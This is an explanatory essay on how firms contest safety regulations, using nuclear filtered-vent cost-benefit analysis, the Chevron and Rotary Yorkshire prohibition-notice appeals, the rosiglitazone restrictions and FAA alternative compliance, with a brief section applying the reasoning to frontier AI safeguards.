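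The backfit rule supports this argument because its test is the increase in *overall* protection. Killar (2003), commenting for the Nuclear Energy Institute on draft guidance for nuclear fuel facilities, proposed wording to make this explicit. Under that wording, the staff should assess a change's effect on the whole facility, because a change may make one safety system more reliable and still add little to the protection of the public.

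In reply, the NRC can reasonably ask whether the doors would hold in a flood that also brought down trees and cut the power, and whether anything obliges the owner to keep them. If the owner fitted the doors voluntarily and may remove them next year, they are a weak reason for leaving the wall as it is.

The order in which the parties consider the measures also affects the answer. The doors make the wall look like poor value, but the doors would have looked like poor value if the owner had built the wall first. A fair analysis compares the wall alone, the doors alone and both together.

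### The British test

Britain has a stricter test, which can reverse the result. The Court of Appeal explained it in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after the side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. An employer had to take precautions that were "reasonably practicable". The court said this meant weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer could leave out a precaution only by proving that this sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

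The judgment sets no figure for how many times larger than the benefit a cost must be to excuse a firm from a safety measure. Suppose a British regulator uses a factor of 10 and accepts the original, undiscounted figures for Corley Bend. The owner would have to spend up to $5.2 million to avert harm worth $520,000, so it would have to build the $3 million wall. Under the American test, it would not.

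The result depends heavily on the factor. At a factor of 2, the owner would have to spend only up to $1.04 million and could refuse. Above about 5.8, the owner could no longer refuse, so a British owner would have good reason to argue about the factor as well as the flood estimate.

The main argument for requiring gross disproportion is that estimates of rare accidents are unreliable, and firms benefit from low ones. The extra margin protects the public if the true risk is higher than estimated, at the expense of the firm that creates the risk. The drawback is that money spent on a small risk is not available for a larger one. At a factor of 10, the owner could have to spend about $90 million for each expected death avoided, when the same sum spent on worn pumps might prevent several. A high factor is easiest to justify when the frequency is very uncertain and the harm would fall on people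 who did not choose the risk, and harder to justify when both sides trust the estimate.

### The dispute over filtered vents

After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, NRC staff had to do this calculation for 31 boiling-water reactors with "Mark I" or "Mark II" containments. A containment is the sealed structure around a reactor that keeps radioactive material in if the fuel melts. These two types are relatively small, so steam and gas raise the pressure inside them quickly.

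Operators can open a vent to relieve the pressure, but at Fukushima they could not get the vents to work properly. In March 2012 the NRC ordered the owners of the 31 reactors to install reliable vents. It justified the order as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not consider cost.

That order did not require the vents to work after the core had melted, when the gas passing through would be highly radioactive. The staff considered two upgrades. One was a vent that would work in a severe accident, which would cost about $2 million per reactor. The other added a filter to catch radioactive material on the way out and would cost about $15 million.

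NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, which the staff sent to the commissioners in November 2012, gives the full calculation. The staff put the frequency of the relevant accidents at 2 in 100,000 per reactor each year. They estimated that a filtered vent would reduce the expected dose to people within 50 miles from 10.2 to 2.0 person-rem a year. They multiplied this reduction of 8.2 person-rem by $2,000 per person-rem, the value then in use, and by 17.6, which represents 25 remaining years discounted at 3 percent. The result was about $290,000. They added other kinds of harm in the same way.

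| Per reactor, best estimate | Severe-accident vent | Vent with filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public health | $150,000 | $290,000 |
| Workers' health | $11,000 | $19,000 |
| Property off the site | $348,000 | $600,000 |
| Property on the site | $268,000 | $430,000 |
| Total benefit | $777,000 | $1,339,000 |
| Total cost | $2,027,000 | $16,127,000 |

Neither upgrade passed. The filter cost about twelve times as much as the harm it would prevent, so it would have failed even with a British factor of 10.

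The staff then tried more pessimistic assumptions about the risk. If accidents were ten times as frequent, the plain vent's benefit exceeded its cost by $5.7 million, but the filter's still fell short by $2.7 million. The filter passed only when the staff also doubled the value of a person-rem to $4,000, and then by just $353,000. With the original accident frequency and all other assumptions unchanged, the filter would still fail at the $5,200 per person-rem that the NRC adopted in 2022, since the best estimate of its benefit would be about $1.8 million.

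Assuming a worse release had a larger effect on the filter's estimated value. The staff's best estimate relied partly on sprays and the pool of water inside the containment, both of which trap radioactive material. In a simulation that assumed they trapped little of it, the economic damage reached $33 billion. At the original accident frequency, preventing that damage was worth $11.6 million per reactor, and the averted radiation dose added $2.8 million. The total, $14.4 million, comes close to the cost of the filter.

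Anyone checking such an analysis has to look for the assumptions behind each total. On slides presenting their recommendation, NRC staff gave the filter's benefit as $1.648 million. That total used $4,000 per person-rem instead of the earlier $2,000, but the slide did not mention the change. The change made no difference to the result here, but it could in a closer case.

### Benefits without a number

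The staff recommended the filter anyway. They acknowledged that the figures alone did not justify it, but NRC guidance let them consider benefits that they could not put into numbers. They offered several:

- Once the core is damaged, a Mark I containment is likely to fail as well. An earlier study of one plant put the chance at about three in four.
- Operators who know that a vent is filtered may open it sooner, which would let out hydrogen before it could explode.
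- A filter could reduce the need to evacuate people, and make it easier for those who left to return.
- An earthquake or flood can damage several reactors on a site at once, and a release from one hampers work on the others.
- Most other countries with reactors of this kind had fitted filters or planned to. Of 44 boiling-water reactors outside the US, 13 had working filters and owners had committed to them at another 25.

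Some of these points are valid criticisms of the calculation. For instance, reactors far from Fukushima shut down after the accident, and the staff's best estimate did not include that kind of loss. The evidence from abroad shows that the technology exists, but it is weaker support for the claim that the benefit justifies the cost, because other countries may use a different test.

The staff acknowledged that, despite their weak containments, these plants had an overall risk of a large release comparable to that of other designs, because they had more ways of getting water to the core and so core damage was less likely. But the staff argued that a long power cut, as at Fukushima, would disable many of those systems.

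The staff also listed uncertainty as a reason to act, which was the weakest part of their case. They had already multiplied the accident frequency by ten to allow for uncertainty, and the filter still failed the cost-benefit test. Counting the same uncertainty again as a separate benefit makes a weak proposal look stronger than it is. A firm can reasonably ask the regulator which number each argument would change, and by roughly how much. For example, if "improved emergency planning" means fewer people evacuated, the staff can at least estimate how many fewer.

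### What the Commission decided

On 19 March 2013 the NRC announced that the commissioners had ordered vents that would work in a severe accident, but not filters. They gave the staff a year to produce a technical evaluation for a possible rule. Any rule was to be final by March 2017. The staff had to consider both filtering the vents and using existing equipment to reduce releases by a similar amount. A letter from the NRC (2013) confirms that vents without filters were the staff's second option.

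The Nuclear Energy Institute praised the delay on filters and Senator Barbara Boxer criticized it, according to ENR's *NRC Moves on a Post-Fukushima Recommendation*.

The Commission required the vent even though it had also failed the calculation. On the staff's best estimate, its cost was more than twice its benefit. A poor ratio of benefit to cost helps a firm, but it does not guarantee that the firm will win when the regulator can also weigh benefits that have no price.

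By June 2015 the staff had changed their minds about the filter. *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (Satorius, 2015) explains why. In 2012 the staff had taken a general figure for the frequency of core damage from earlier studies. They now modelled the steps from a long power cut to a release, including earthquakes, equipment failures and operators' mistakes, and got a lower frequency. They also found that pumping in water from outside would prevent many containment failures without a filter. The industry already planned to do this to comply with the 2013 order, so requiring it would add very little cost.

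This is the marginal benefit argument again. A filter adds less safety once a plant has a tougher vent and a way to add water, and it adds none if the radioactive material escapes by another route.

The staff also concluded that filters would not make a *substantial* difference to safety, so the case for requiring them failed before cost was considered. The risk of fatal cancer to people near the plants was already less than a tenth of the NRC's safety goal. Even when the staff assumed that nobody evacuated, the accident they tested stayed within the goals.

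The problem with using that threshold for a filter is that the goals measure only the risk to people's health, which evacuation already protects fairly well. Evacuation does not protect farms, houses and businesses, which made up the largest part of the filter's benefit in 2012. A measure that mainly keeps land clean can therefore fail the test of substantial safety before anyone considers its main purpose. In this case, the outcome would probably have been the same if the test had included property, because the filter had also failed the cost calculation, which did include it.

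In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3–1 against seeking public comment on filters, with Jeff Baran dissenting, according to a press release (2015) from the office of Senator Edward Markey, who had campaigned for filters. The Enformable article *A Fukushima Lesson Unlearned* (2015) called the vote a gag order on the public and pointed out that Japan's regulator had made filters a condition of restarting reactors.

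The critics' objection to the procedure is stronger than their case for the filter. The 2012 figures were already unfavorable to the filter, and the 2015 analysis made them worse. But the 2015 analysis relied on a new estimate of accident frequency, and a comment period would have given outsiders a formal chance to test it.

### How far to trust the estimates

A firm that opposes a requirement has reason to overestimate its cost, and regulatory staff who want the requirement have reason to underestimate it. The staff based their $2 million estimate for the vent mainly on judgement and rough figures for time and materials. They based their $15 million estimate for the filter on discussions with foreign plants, suppliers and others, some of whom thought the true cost could be two or three times higher.

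Estimates made in advance can also be too high, because a firm may price the obvious solution and find a cheaper one only when it has to start work, as the industry did with water addition. A cost estimate should therefore cover alternatives as well as the design the regulator first had in mind. Invoices from plants that have already done the work are better evidence than a supplier's quotation.

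The filter's cost was still more certain than its benefit. Cost estimates ranged from $15 million to $45 million, a factor of three, while the staff varied the accident frequency by a factor of ten. Estimates of off-site damage ranged from $850 million in one simulation to $33 billion in total economic costs in the worst one, a factor of nearly 40. The filter had already failed the cost-benefit test at the lowest price, so showing that it would cost $45 million would have added little to the industry's case, though price mattered more for the plain vent.

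Accident frequencies are much harder to check than cost estimates, which people can check once the work is finished. The 31 reactors had an average of 25 years left, or 775 reactor-years in all. At the staff's best estimate, the chance that none of them would suffer a relevant accident in that time is about 98 percent, and if the true frequency were ten times higher, it would still be about 86 percent. Decades without an accident would therefore be weak evidence of which figure was right, even though the choice of figure decided whether the vent was worth its cost.

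A firm contesting the frequency therefore has to challenge the parts of the estimate that it can test, such as how often a pump fails to start or how high the river has risen. It should also show how changing them affects the result. The staff's 2015 analysis was more persuasive than the 2012 analysis because it identified which failures contributed most to the risk, so a critic could dispute them one at a time.

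### Why the calculation is hard for AI

An AI developer making the same argument would have trouble estimating each term in the formula, especially the frequency of accidents.

Nuclear engineers can estimate how often an accident will happen by combining the rates of the events that could lead to it, because they have records of earthquakes, power cuts and failed valves. A frontier model has no comparable parts with known failure rates. Its developer may also replace it within a year or two, and the old model's record is an uncertain guide to how the new one will behave.

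Much of the harm that worries regulators would also involve someone misusing a model on purpose. The nuclear calculation is little help in estimating this harm, because the staff's 2015 analysis left out sabotage and terrorism. Unlike a flood, an attacker who finds one route blocked can try another. A safeguard that stops 90 percent of known attacks today may stop a much smaller share once attackers adapt.

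The other terms are difficult too. No unit like the person-rem covers deaths, stolen money and damaged computer systems. A single model's remaining life may be so short that almost no safeguard looks worthwhile, though a safeguard might pass easily if the developer could also use it on the next five models. The marginal benefit depends on what people could do without the model, which became an issue in the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

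The parties can still calculate how likely an accident would have to be for a requirement's benefit to equal its cost. NRC staff charted a similar calculation for the filter. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $50 million a year and would halve the chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The safeguard would break even if the chance of an accident without it were 1 percent a year. Under the British test with a factor of 10, the developer would have to adopt it once that chance reached 0.1 percent a year.

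This gives the two sides a specific threshold to argue about. The developer has to explain why the chance is below 1 percent, and the regulator has to explain why it is above. If neither can, the side with the burden of proof loses.

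## Getting a requirement lifted with new evidence

A firm's best evidence may arrive after the regulator has decided. Suppose the owner of Corley Bend drills its sediment cores only after the NRC has ordered a higher wall, and the laboratory takes another year to report that they show no large flood. Whoever hears the owner's challenge could ask either of two questions:

- Was the order right on what the NRC knew, or should have known, when it made it?
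- Is the order right on what people know now?

The cores are irrelevant to the first question but might settle the second. The owner usually can't choose between them, because each tribunal, court or agency has its own rules about what evidence it will hear. In Britain, judges disagreed for several years about which question a safety tribunal should ask. The UK Supreme Court ended the disagreement in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), a case about corroded stairs.

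### The stairs to the helideck

Chevron operated a floating oil production vessel in the North Sea, the Captain, which people reached mainly by helicopter. An inspector from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, made a routine visit in April 2013, according to Compass Chambers' *HM Inspector of Health & Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018). He and three specialist colleagues examined the stairways and gratings leading to the helideck and thought corrosion had weakened the steel so much that someone could fall through. The inspector served a prohibition notice, which bans an activity until the firm has dealt with the danger.

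Chevron appealed in May to an employment tribunal, the body that hears such cases. In July the company removed the steel from the installation and sent it for testing. The experts reported in March 2014 that all of it except one panel passed the British Standard strength test. An inspector had damaged that panel by hitting it with a fire axe to see how corroded it was, so nobody could tell whether it would otherwise have passed.

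The HSE argued that the tribunal should ignore these results because the inspector could not have had them in April 2013. As a precaution, the tribunal considered the case both with and without the results. On the information the inspector had or should have had, it would have kept the notice in a modified form. With the test results, it found that there had been no risk of serious injury, and it cancelled the notice.

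Scotland's appeal court, the Inner House, agreed with the tribunal in 2016. But the English Court of Appeal had decided the opposite in June 2015, in a case about electrical equipment.

### The wires in Leeds

On 13 December 2012, HSE inspectors visited a construction site in Leeds where a subcontractor, Rotary Yorkshire, was installing mechanical and electrical plant. The High Court's *Rotary Yorkshire Ltd v Hague (HM's Health & Safety Inspectors)* (2014) describes a high-voltage room with exposed conductors, which could kill or badly burn anyone who touched them if they were live. The firm had no documents to prove the conductors were dead, and nobody on site that day was authorised to test them, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2015). The inspectors served a prohibition notice.

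An authorised person tested the conductors the next day and found that they were dead and had been during the inspection. That ended the prohibition, but the firm still wanted the notice cancelled. The HSE keeps a public database of notices, and a firm can lose contracts because of an entry.

*The first word in Enforcement Notices* (2016), an article by barristers at Pump Court, describes a case in which a tribunal refused to cancel an enforcement notice but changed its wording. The inspectors had written that the conductors "can be energised and made live", and the tribunal replaced this with "are exposed and cannot be proved dead". This changed the claim from one about the equipment to one about what anyone could prove on the day, which no later test could contradict.

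The High Court cancelled the notice because the inspectors could have ordered the firm to leave the room undisturbed until someone tested the conductors. The Court of Appeal reversed this decision, holding that the judge had power only to correct legal errors and had substituted his own view of the facts.

The Court of Appeal also ruled on later evidence. According to the case digest *Hague (Inspector of Health and Safety) v Rotary Yorkshire Ltd*, Lord Justice Laws thought that a tribunal should ask only whether the facts that the inspector knew, or ought to have known, justified the notice. He reasoned that an inspector has to prevent injuries at the time, possibly in an emergency, and may be right to act on a danger that later turns out not to exist. If the tribunal considered later evidence, an appeal could cast doubt on a notice that it had been the inspector's duty to serve.

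### Why the Supreme Court admitted the tests

All five Supreme Court judges sided with Chevron. Both sides already agreed that a tribunal decides the facts for itself, with due regard to the inspector's expertise, and asks whether there was a risk on the day of the notice. Lady Black, who wrote the judgment, saw no good reason to decide how strong the steel was without looking at the tests on it. The inspector needed only an opinion to issue the notice, but Chevron was appealing against the notice itself.

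She also pointed out that the law gave an inspector no way to withdraw a prohibition notice that had taken effect immediately, even if the firm's evidence convinced him. The HSE interpreted the law to mean that an appeal could not remove the notice either. A firm might therefore have to carry out repairs that its tests had shown to be unnecessary before it could use its stairs again.

The HSE replied that in such a case an inspector wouldn't enforce the notice. Lady Black thought this still left the firm exposed to prosecution, however unlikely, and to reputational damage from the notice. Not enforcing the notice also offered no solution where the inspector and the firm disagreed about what the new evidence showed.

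Another worry was that inspectors would hesitate to act if a tribunal could later prove them wrong. Lady Black answered that cancelling a notice on new evidence is no criticism of the inspector, who often has to decide urgently with incomplete information. Inspectors might act more readily if they know someone can correct a mistake. The notice normally stays in force during the appeal, so it continues to protect people. A firm that breaks it commits an offence even if the tribunal later cancels the notice.

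This reasoning is most convincing on whether a ban should continue, since nobody benefits from a ban on using sound stairs. It is less convincing on the public database. Rotary Yorkshire could not show on the day that its wires were dead, and a future customer might reasonably want to know that, but will never find out if a tribunal cancels the notice. Lady Black thought that the disruption caused by a notice would give firms plenty of reason to keep their safety records in order. She is probably right about large installations, but the incentive is weaker when the disruption lasts a day, as it did in Leeds.

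The ruling made appeals more useful to firms. The lawyer Gunnyeon (2018) writes in *HSE appeals* that notices had been hard to overturn even where a company could show there had been no risk. The burden of proof also helps firms somewhat. According to Pump Court, before the Chevron ruling the HSE had to show that a risk probably existed. Where that applies, a gap in the evidence counts against the HSE. This may help explain why the panel with the axe damage did not save the notice, though Lady Black did not discuss the point.

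### Evidence about the day of the notice

A British tribunal can now hear evidence that came to light after an inspector served a notice, but the evidence still has to bear on the situation at the time of the notice. Chevron tested the same steel the inspector had seen. Tests on new stairs would have shown that the danger had gone, but not that it had never existed.

The sediment cores at Corley Bend would pass this test because they record floods from before the order. If the owner moved its pumps uphill after the order, it would have a reason to ask the NRC to relax the requirement, but the move would not show that the order had been wrong.

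Rotary Yorkshire's case is harder. Its test proved that the conductors were dead during the inspection, but according to the original notice they could be made live, and someone might have switched on the power an hour later. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, the firm could use its test but might still lose. The owner of a flood wall that has stayed dry for ten years has the same difficulty, because those years don't rule out a future flood.

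Evidence can also be admissible but too weak to decide the matter. The cores show no large flood in 2,000 years. If floods above seven metres occur once in 100,000 years, as in the earlier calculation, the chance of finding none in the cores is about 98 percent. If they are ten times as common, the chance is still 82 percent, so the cores barely help to distinguish the two rates.

A rough formula shows what the cores can rule out. If an event has not happened in *N* years, its frequency is below 3/*N* a year with 95 percent confidence. For 2,000 years without a flood, that limit is about 1 in 670 a year. To exclude a frequency of 1 in 100,000 in the same way, the owner would need 300,000 years of sediment. Hydrologists can go further by extrapolating from smaller floods, but the two sides would then argue about the extrapolation. The cores would be much better evidence if the NRC had claimed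 that a seven-metre flood came every 200 years.

### Taking new data back to the agency

US courts normally review an agency's decision on the record the agency had at the time. A judge hearing the owner's case would probably not consider cores that arrived a year later, however good they were. The owner would have to take them to the NRC and ask it to change the order.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the US, has a similar rule for appeals inside the agency. The FDA's *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017), a guidance document that does not bind the agency, describes the procedure:

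1. The firm asks the officials who made the decision to reconsider it, without giving them any new data or analysis.
2. If they refuse, the firm appeals to the next level of management. It has to confirm that the appeal contains no new information. For most drug applications the FDA aims to respond within 30 days, though it may only ask for clarification or a meeting.
3. The firm can repeat the appeal at each higher level, and can finally ask the Commissioner, who heads the agency and may decline to look at it.

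The firm can ask for an outside advisory committee at any point, but the committee's advice is not binding.

A firm with new data has to submit it to the original FDA reviewers and can't take it straight to a manager. The same applies to a new analysis of old data, such as rerun statistics from a trial the FDA has already reviewed, because the official who made the original decision might have decided differently after seeing it.

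This rule makes sense because a senior official has less time to check a clinical trial than the specialists do, and because firms might otherwise hold back data in the hope of a more sympathetic audience. The disadvantage is that the people who made the decision are the first to judge the evidence against it. If they reject it, the firm can appeal again with the new data in the file, so the rule delays an independent review of the evidence but doesn't prevent one.

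The guidance does not cover disputes over safety programmes that the FDA imposes or changes after approving a drug. A firm can take those to a separate body, the Drug Safety Oversight Board. The restrictions on the diabetes drug rosiglitazone were such a programme, but the evidence that ended them came from a study the FDA had requested.

### The restrictions on rosiglitazone

GlaxoSmithKline sold rosiglitazone as Avandia. In 2007, researchers pooled 42 randomised trials and found that patients on the drug had 43 percent higher odds of a heart attack. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 3 to 98 percent, according to the review article *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. Most of the trials were short, and many had never been published. The FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind.

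GlaxoSmithKline already had a long trial, RECORD, under way. It randomly assigned 4,447 patients either to rosiglitazone plus one of two older drugs or to the two older drugs together, and followed them for an average of five and a half years. The investigators had decided in advance that the main question was whether rosiglitazone raised the rate of cardiovascular death or hospital admission by more than 20 percent.

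They reported the result as a hazard ratio, the rate of events in one group divided by the rate in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.2 means a 20 percent higher rate with rosiglitazone. An early FDA safety notice gives the ratio as 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.16. The whole interval was below 1.2, so the drug passed. The results appeared in June 2009.

The FDA restricted the drug in 2010 anyway. RECORD was an open-label trial, so doctors and patients knew who was taking which treatment. According to Medical Xpress (2013), the FDA's staff scientists thought the trial was unreliable and had missed heart attacks, while the agency's leaders generally accepted the findings. The agency therefore told GlaxoSmithKline to obtain an independent check of the patients' records. MDedge reported that Joshua Sharfstein, a senior FDA official, wanted to catch events that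 "might have not been properly referred to the adjudication committee", the group of doctors who decided what counted as a heart attack.

Until then, doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol in a special programme before anyone could prescribe, dispense or take the drug. The FDA (2011) announced further restrictions on its use the following May. European regulators took the drug off the market, according to the review *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease*.

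### Checking the trial again

The Duke Clinical Research Institute, part of Duke University, did the reevaluation, and GlaxoSmithKline paid for it. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes the method. The FDA, the company and members of the trial's steering committee all commented on the plan before the work began. A computer program then searched the trial's database for anything that might be a heart attack or stroke, and staff read the case reports. They found 2,911 possible events, including deaths. After they removed duplicates and false leads, 2,210 remained.

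Two doctors reviewed each of these without knowing which drug the patient had taken. If they disagreed, a committee of at least three decided. The reviewers first used RECORD's own definitions and then broader draft definitions from the FDA, which also counted heart attacks and strokes in patients who had not been admitted to hospital.

| Hazard ratio for rosiglitazone (95 percent interval) | Original trial committee | Duke, original definitions | Duke, FDA definitions |
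| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) | 0.97 (0.79–1.18) |
| Heart attack | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) | 1.15 (0.82–1.62) |
| Stroke | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) | 0.82 (0.57–1.18) |
| Death from any cause | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

The results barely changed. The Duke team found only 11 heart attacks that the first committee had not reported, five on rosiglitazone and six on the older drugs, and rejected three that the committee had counted. The two teams differed most in how they classified deaths, agreeing on the cause in 79 percent of the cases that both reviewed. Duke's doctors more often called the cause unknown, and the analysis counted deaths of unknown cause as cardiovascular.

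In June 2013, 26 outside advisers voted on what to do about the restrictions on Avandia. Seven wanted to remove them and 13 to modify them, 12 of whom wanted them eased. Five voted to keep them and one to withdraw the drug, according to BioCentury's *FDA panel backs looser Avandia REMS* (2013). On 25 November the FDA (2013) announced that it was requiring the removal of some restrictions. The agency said its level of concern was "considerably reduced", in a statement quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013).

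The FDA no longer required anyone to enrol in the rosiglitazone programme, but manufacturers still had to train doctors and write to them about the new findings, according to a copy of the agency's notice, *Rosiglitazone-containing Diabetes Medicines* (2013). The FDA (2015) ended the rest of the programme two years later, after the manufacturers had done both and no new safety problem had appeared.

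### What the second look left open

The FDA changed its policy without learning much more about the risk of heart attack. RECORD's estimated risk ratio for heart attack was 1.14 before the check and 1.13 after it, and the confidence interval still reached 1.59. The 2007 analysis had found a 43 percent increase in the odds, which for an event this rare is close to a ratio of 1.43, well inside that interval. RECORD therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the earlier warning. All 26 advisers said they could not completely rule out a risk.

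This is mostly a problem of size. The precision of a hazard ratio depends on the number of events, *d*, more than on the number of patients. When the two groups are about equal, the 95 percent interval runs roughly from the estimate divided by a factor to the estimate multiplied by it, where

factor = e^(3.92/√*d*)

In the Duke analysis, 128 patients had heart attacks, which gives a factor of about 1.41. Dividing and multiplying 1.13 by that factor gives 0.80 and 1.60, almost exactly the published interval.

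The same formula shows how large a trial would have to be. Suppose rosiglitazone has no effect on heart attacks, and the company wants an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 43 percent increase. It would need a trial in which about 245 patients had heart attacks, nearly twice as many as in RECORD. To rule out a 20 percent increase, it would need about 945, more than seven times as many as in RECORD.

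RECORD was large enough to study hospital admissions, the outcome its designers had chosen, but the dispute was about heart attacks, which are much less common. A firm planning a study to overturn a restriction should therefore start with the harm that worries the regulator and work out how many cases of it the study would need to observe.

Mahaffey and colleagues acknowledged other limits. The reviewers thought they had too little information to be confident about 35 percent of the events. Tracing missing patients added only 328 person-years to a total of 25,833, partly because many research groups had disbanded and some countries did not allow access to records. The team could hide the treatment from its own reviewers, but doctors and patients had known it during the trial. Any heart attack that a doctor failed to report then was probably still missing in 2013.

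According to the paper, the best way to settle the question would have been a large trial in which neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking the drug. GlaxoSmithKline had started a trial called TIDE to compare the heart risks of rosiglitazone with those of a similar drug, but the FDA ended it when it imposed the restrictions. Janet Woodcock, another senior FDA official, said that the check on RECORD should provide the answers. The agency had an understandable reason to stop the trial, since patients would be taking a drug it suspected of causing heart attacks. But this meant the firm could no longer collect the best evidence on whether the restrictions were right.

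When a regulator has banned the activity that would produce the evidence, a firm usually has to re-examine old data or find a safe substitute, and both leave more doubt than a direct test. Chevron did not face this problem, because engineers can test a staircase to breaking point with nobody on it.

On balance, the evidence supports the FDA's decision to ease the restrictions. The 2007 finding came from short trials in which nobody had checked the heart attacks consistently. RECORD was longer, a second team had reviewed its records, and slightly fewer patients had died on rosiglitazone than on the older drugs. However, the data could not exclude a 59 percent increase in heart attacks, which would have meant about 16 extra per 1,000 patients over the trial. Someone who thinks a firm should have to prove a drug safe before the regulator relaxes a restriction would have kept the programme. The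 FDA seems to have asked whether there was still enough evidence of harm to justify it.

The firm gained little commercially. Only about 4,600 patients in the US were still taking rosiglitazone by the 2013 meeting, according to Healio (2013). AJMC, a managed-care journal, reported that most people considered the decision moot.

### What helped the two firms

Chevron and GlaxoSmithKline both addressed the reason the regulator had given. The inspector wrote that corrosion had weakened the steel, so Chevron measured its strength. The FDA's scientists said that RECORD had missed heart attacks, so the Duke team looked for any it had missed. A study showing that few people used the stairs, or that rosiglitazone controlled blood sugar well, would not have addressed those concerns.

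Chevron took its pass mark from a British Standard, and the Duke team used definitions that the trial's investigators or the FDA had written, so neither firm set its own. This matters because a firm that picks its measure after seeing the results can usually find one that it passes.

Independent checking probably made the most difference in getting the restrictions on rosiglitazone eased. The FDA imposed them in 2010 even though the company had a favourable trial, and eased them in 2013 when the trial's numbers were almost the same. The main new fact was that another group of doctors had gone through the records and reached the same result. The check was not fully independent, since the company paid for it and some of the paper's authors had ties to the company or the original trial. But the FDA had asked for the check and had seen the plan in advance, which made the result harder for its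 own scientists to dismiss.

Both cases also show the value of keeping the original material. Chevron could test the same steel that the inspector had condemned, except for the panel that he or a colleague had damaged. The Duke team had the trial's database but struggled to get anything more from clinics that had moved on to other work. At Corley Bend, the owner should photograph the river bank, store spare cores and keep the laboratory's raw data before starting any building work that might destroy evidence.

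A firm should also find out early which bodies may consider its evidence. Rotary Yorkshire had its test result within a day but still lost because the English courts would not consider it. Less than three years after that ruling, Chevron won with the same kind of evidence, but the dispute over whether it could use its tests ended almost five years after the inspection.

### How far three cases can be generalised

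Three cases can suggest what to try, but they can't show how often it works. Lawyers report cases that change the law, and journalists report drugs that many people have taken. Neither would report a firm that tested its stairs, found them weak and quietly replaced them, or one whose new data quickly persuaded an inspector.

The comparison between 2010 and 2013 is also imperfect because more than the independent check had changed. Far fewer people were taking rosiglitazone by 2013, so a mistake would have hurt fewer patients. The FDA might have demanded stronger evidence for a drug with a million users. Other doubts about the drug could also have grown or faded over those three years.

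The British cases have a narrower lesson. Chevron could prove its point with a strength test that had an agreed pass mark and took a few months, but few disputes about rare accidents have such a test. The owner of Corley Bend can copy Chevron's method of going back to the original material, but it cannot expect to settle the question of flood risk with its cores as Chevron settled the strength of the steel with its tests.

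## Offering an equivalent measure and seeking a stay

A dispute about evidence can last for years, and the firm usually has to comply with the requirement in the meantime. To reduce that burden, the owner of Corley Bend can offer the NRC a different way to protect the plant, or it can ask for a stay.

### How the FAA approves alternatives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has a well-documented procedure for considering equivalent measures. When it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to affect other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, which may require operators to inspect a part, replace it or stop making certain kinds of flight. An operator that wants to take a different measure must get the FAA to approve an "alternative method of compliance".

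The FAA's *Airworthiness Directive (AD)* explains why the agency allows this. A directive gives one way to fix a problem, and there may be others. Some owners have also modified their aircraft so much that they can't follow the directive's instructions, and without an alternative they would have to ground the aircraft.

The procedure has five steps:

1. The operator writes a proposal. It identifies the aircraft and the paragraphs of the directive, and describes what it would do instead. It can also ask just for more time.
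2. It adds data to show that the proposal provides "an acceptable level of safety". If the directive requires an inspection for cracks, for example, the operator might show that another inspection method also finds them.
3. It sends the proposal to its principal inspector, the FAA official who knows its operations best. The inspector can add comments and passes the proposal to the manager of the technical office named in the directive.
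4. The manager approves or refuses it. For some directives, the FAA lets authorised engineers at the manufacturer decide.
5. The operator waits for written approval before using the alternative, and then records it in the aircraft's maintenance records.

The core of this procedure is one paragraph of federal regulation, 14 CFR 39.19, which lets anyone make a proposal. The rest comes from the FAA's *Alternative Methods of Compliance* (2016), a guide for applicants.

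Under the guide, even correcting an obvious typo counts as a departure from the mandatory instructions. If they tell a mechanic to use "lint-free clothes" instead of cloths, someone still has to apply for an alternative. Since 2010 the FAA has also considered urgent requests outside office hours, though it does not intend this service for airlines that failed to plan.

If the FAA later decides that an approved alternative isn't safe enough, it revokes the approval by letter, and the operator must follow the directive or get another alternative approved. Some approvals cover several operators, and the FAA may not know who is using them, so it ends those by issuing a new directive.

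### Altimeters and 5G

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing a signal off the ground. Pilots and automatic systems rely on it when landing in poor visibility. In late 2021 phone companies were about to start transmitting 5G at 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz, not far below the altimeters' band of 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz. The FAA feared that an altimeter might pick up the 5G signals and give a false height when the aircraft was just above the runway.

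The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2021) applied to 6,834 US aircraft. It banned certain low-visibility landings at airports that the agency would list in notices to pilots. Because the phone companies planned to switch on the masts on 5 January 2022, the FAA adopted the directive in December without asking for comments first.

The FAA estimated the cost at $85 per aircraft, for an hour's work on the flight manual. The agency did not yet know which airports would have masts nearby, so it left out diverted and cancelled flights, which were probably the airlines' main worry.

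An airline would have struggled to show that the whole directive was wrong. An industry task force had predicted harmful interference on all types of civil aircraft, and the FAA had seen no information showing that altimeters were immune. But altimeters differ in how well they reject signals outside their own band, and the directive invited operators to submit data showing that particular models were not susceptible. An airline with resistant altimeters could therefore get relief without showing that other airlines' altimeters were resistant too.

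The FAA's proposal for a replacement directive, *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes*, says the agency had reviewed data from dozens of requests by January 2023. As part of the approval process, the agency used data on mast locations to produce monthly lists of cleared runways.

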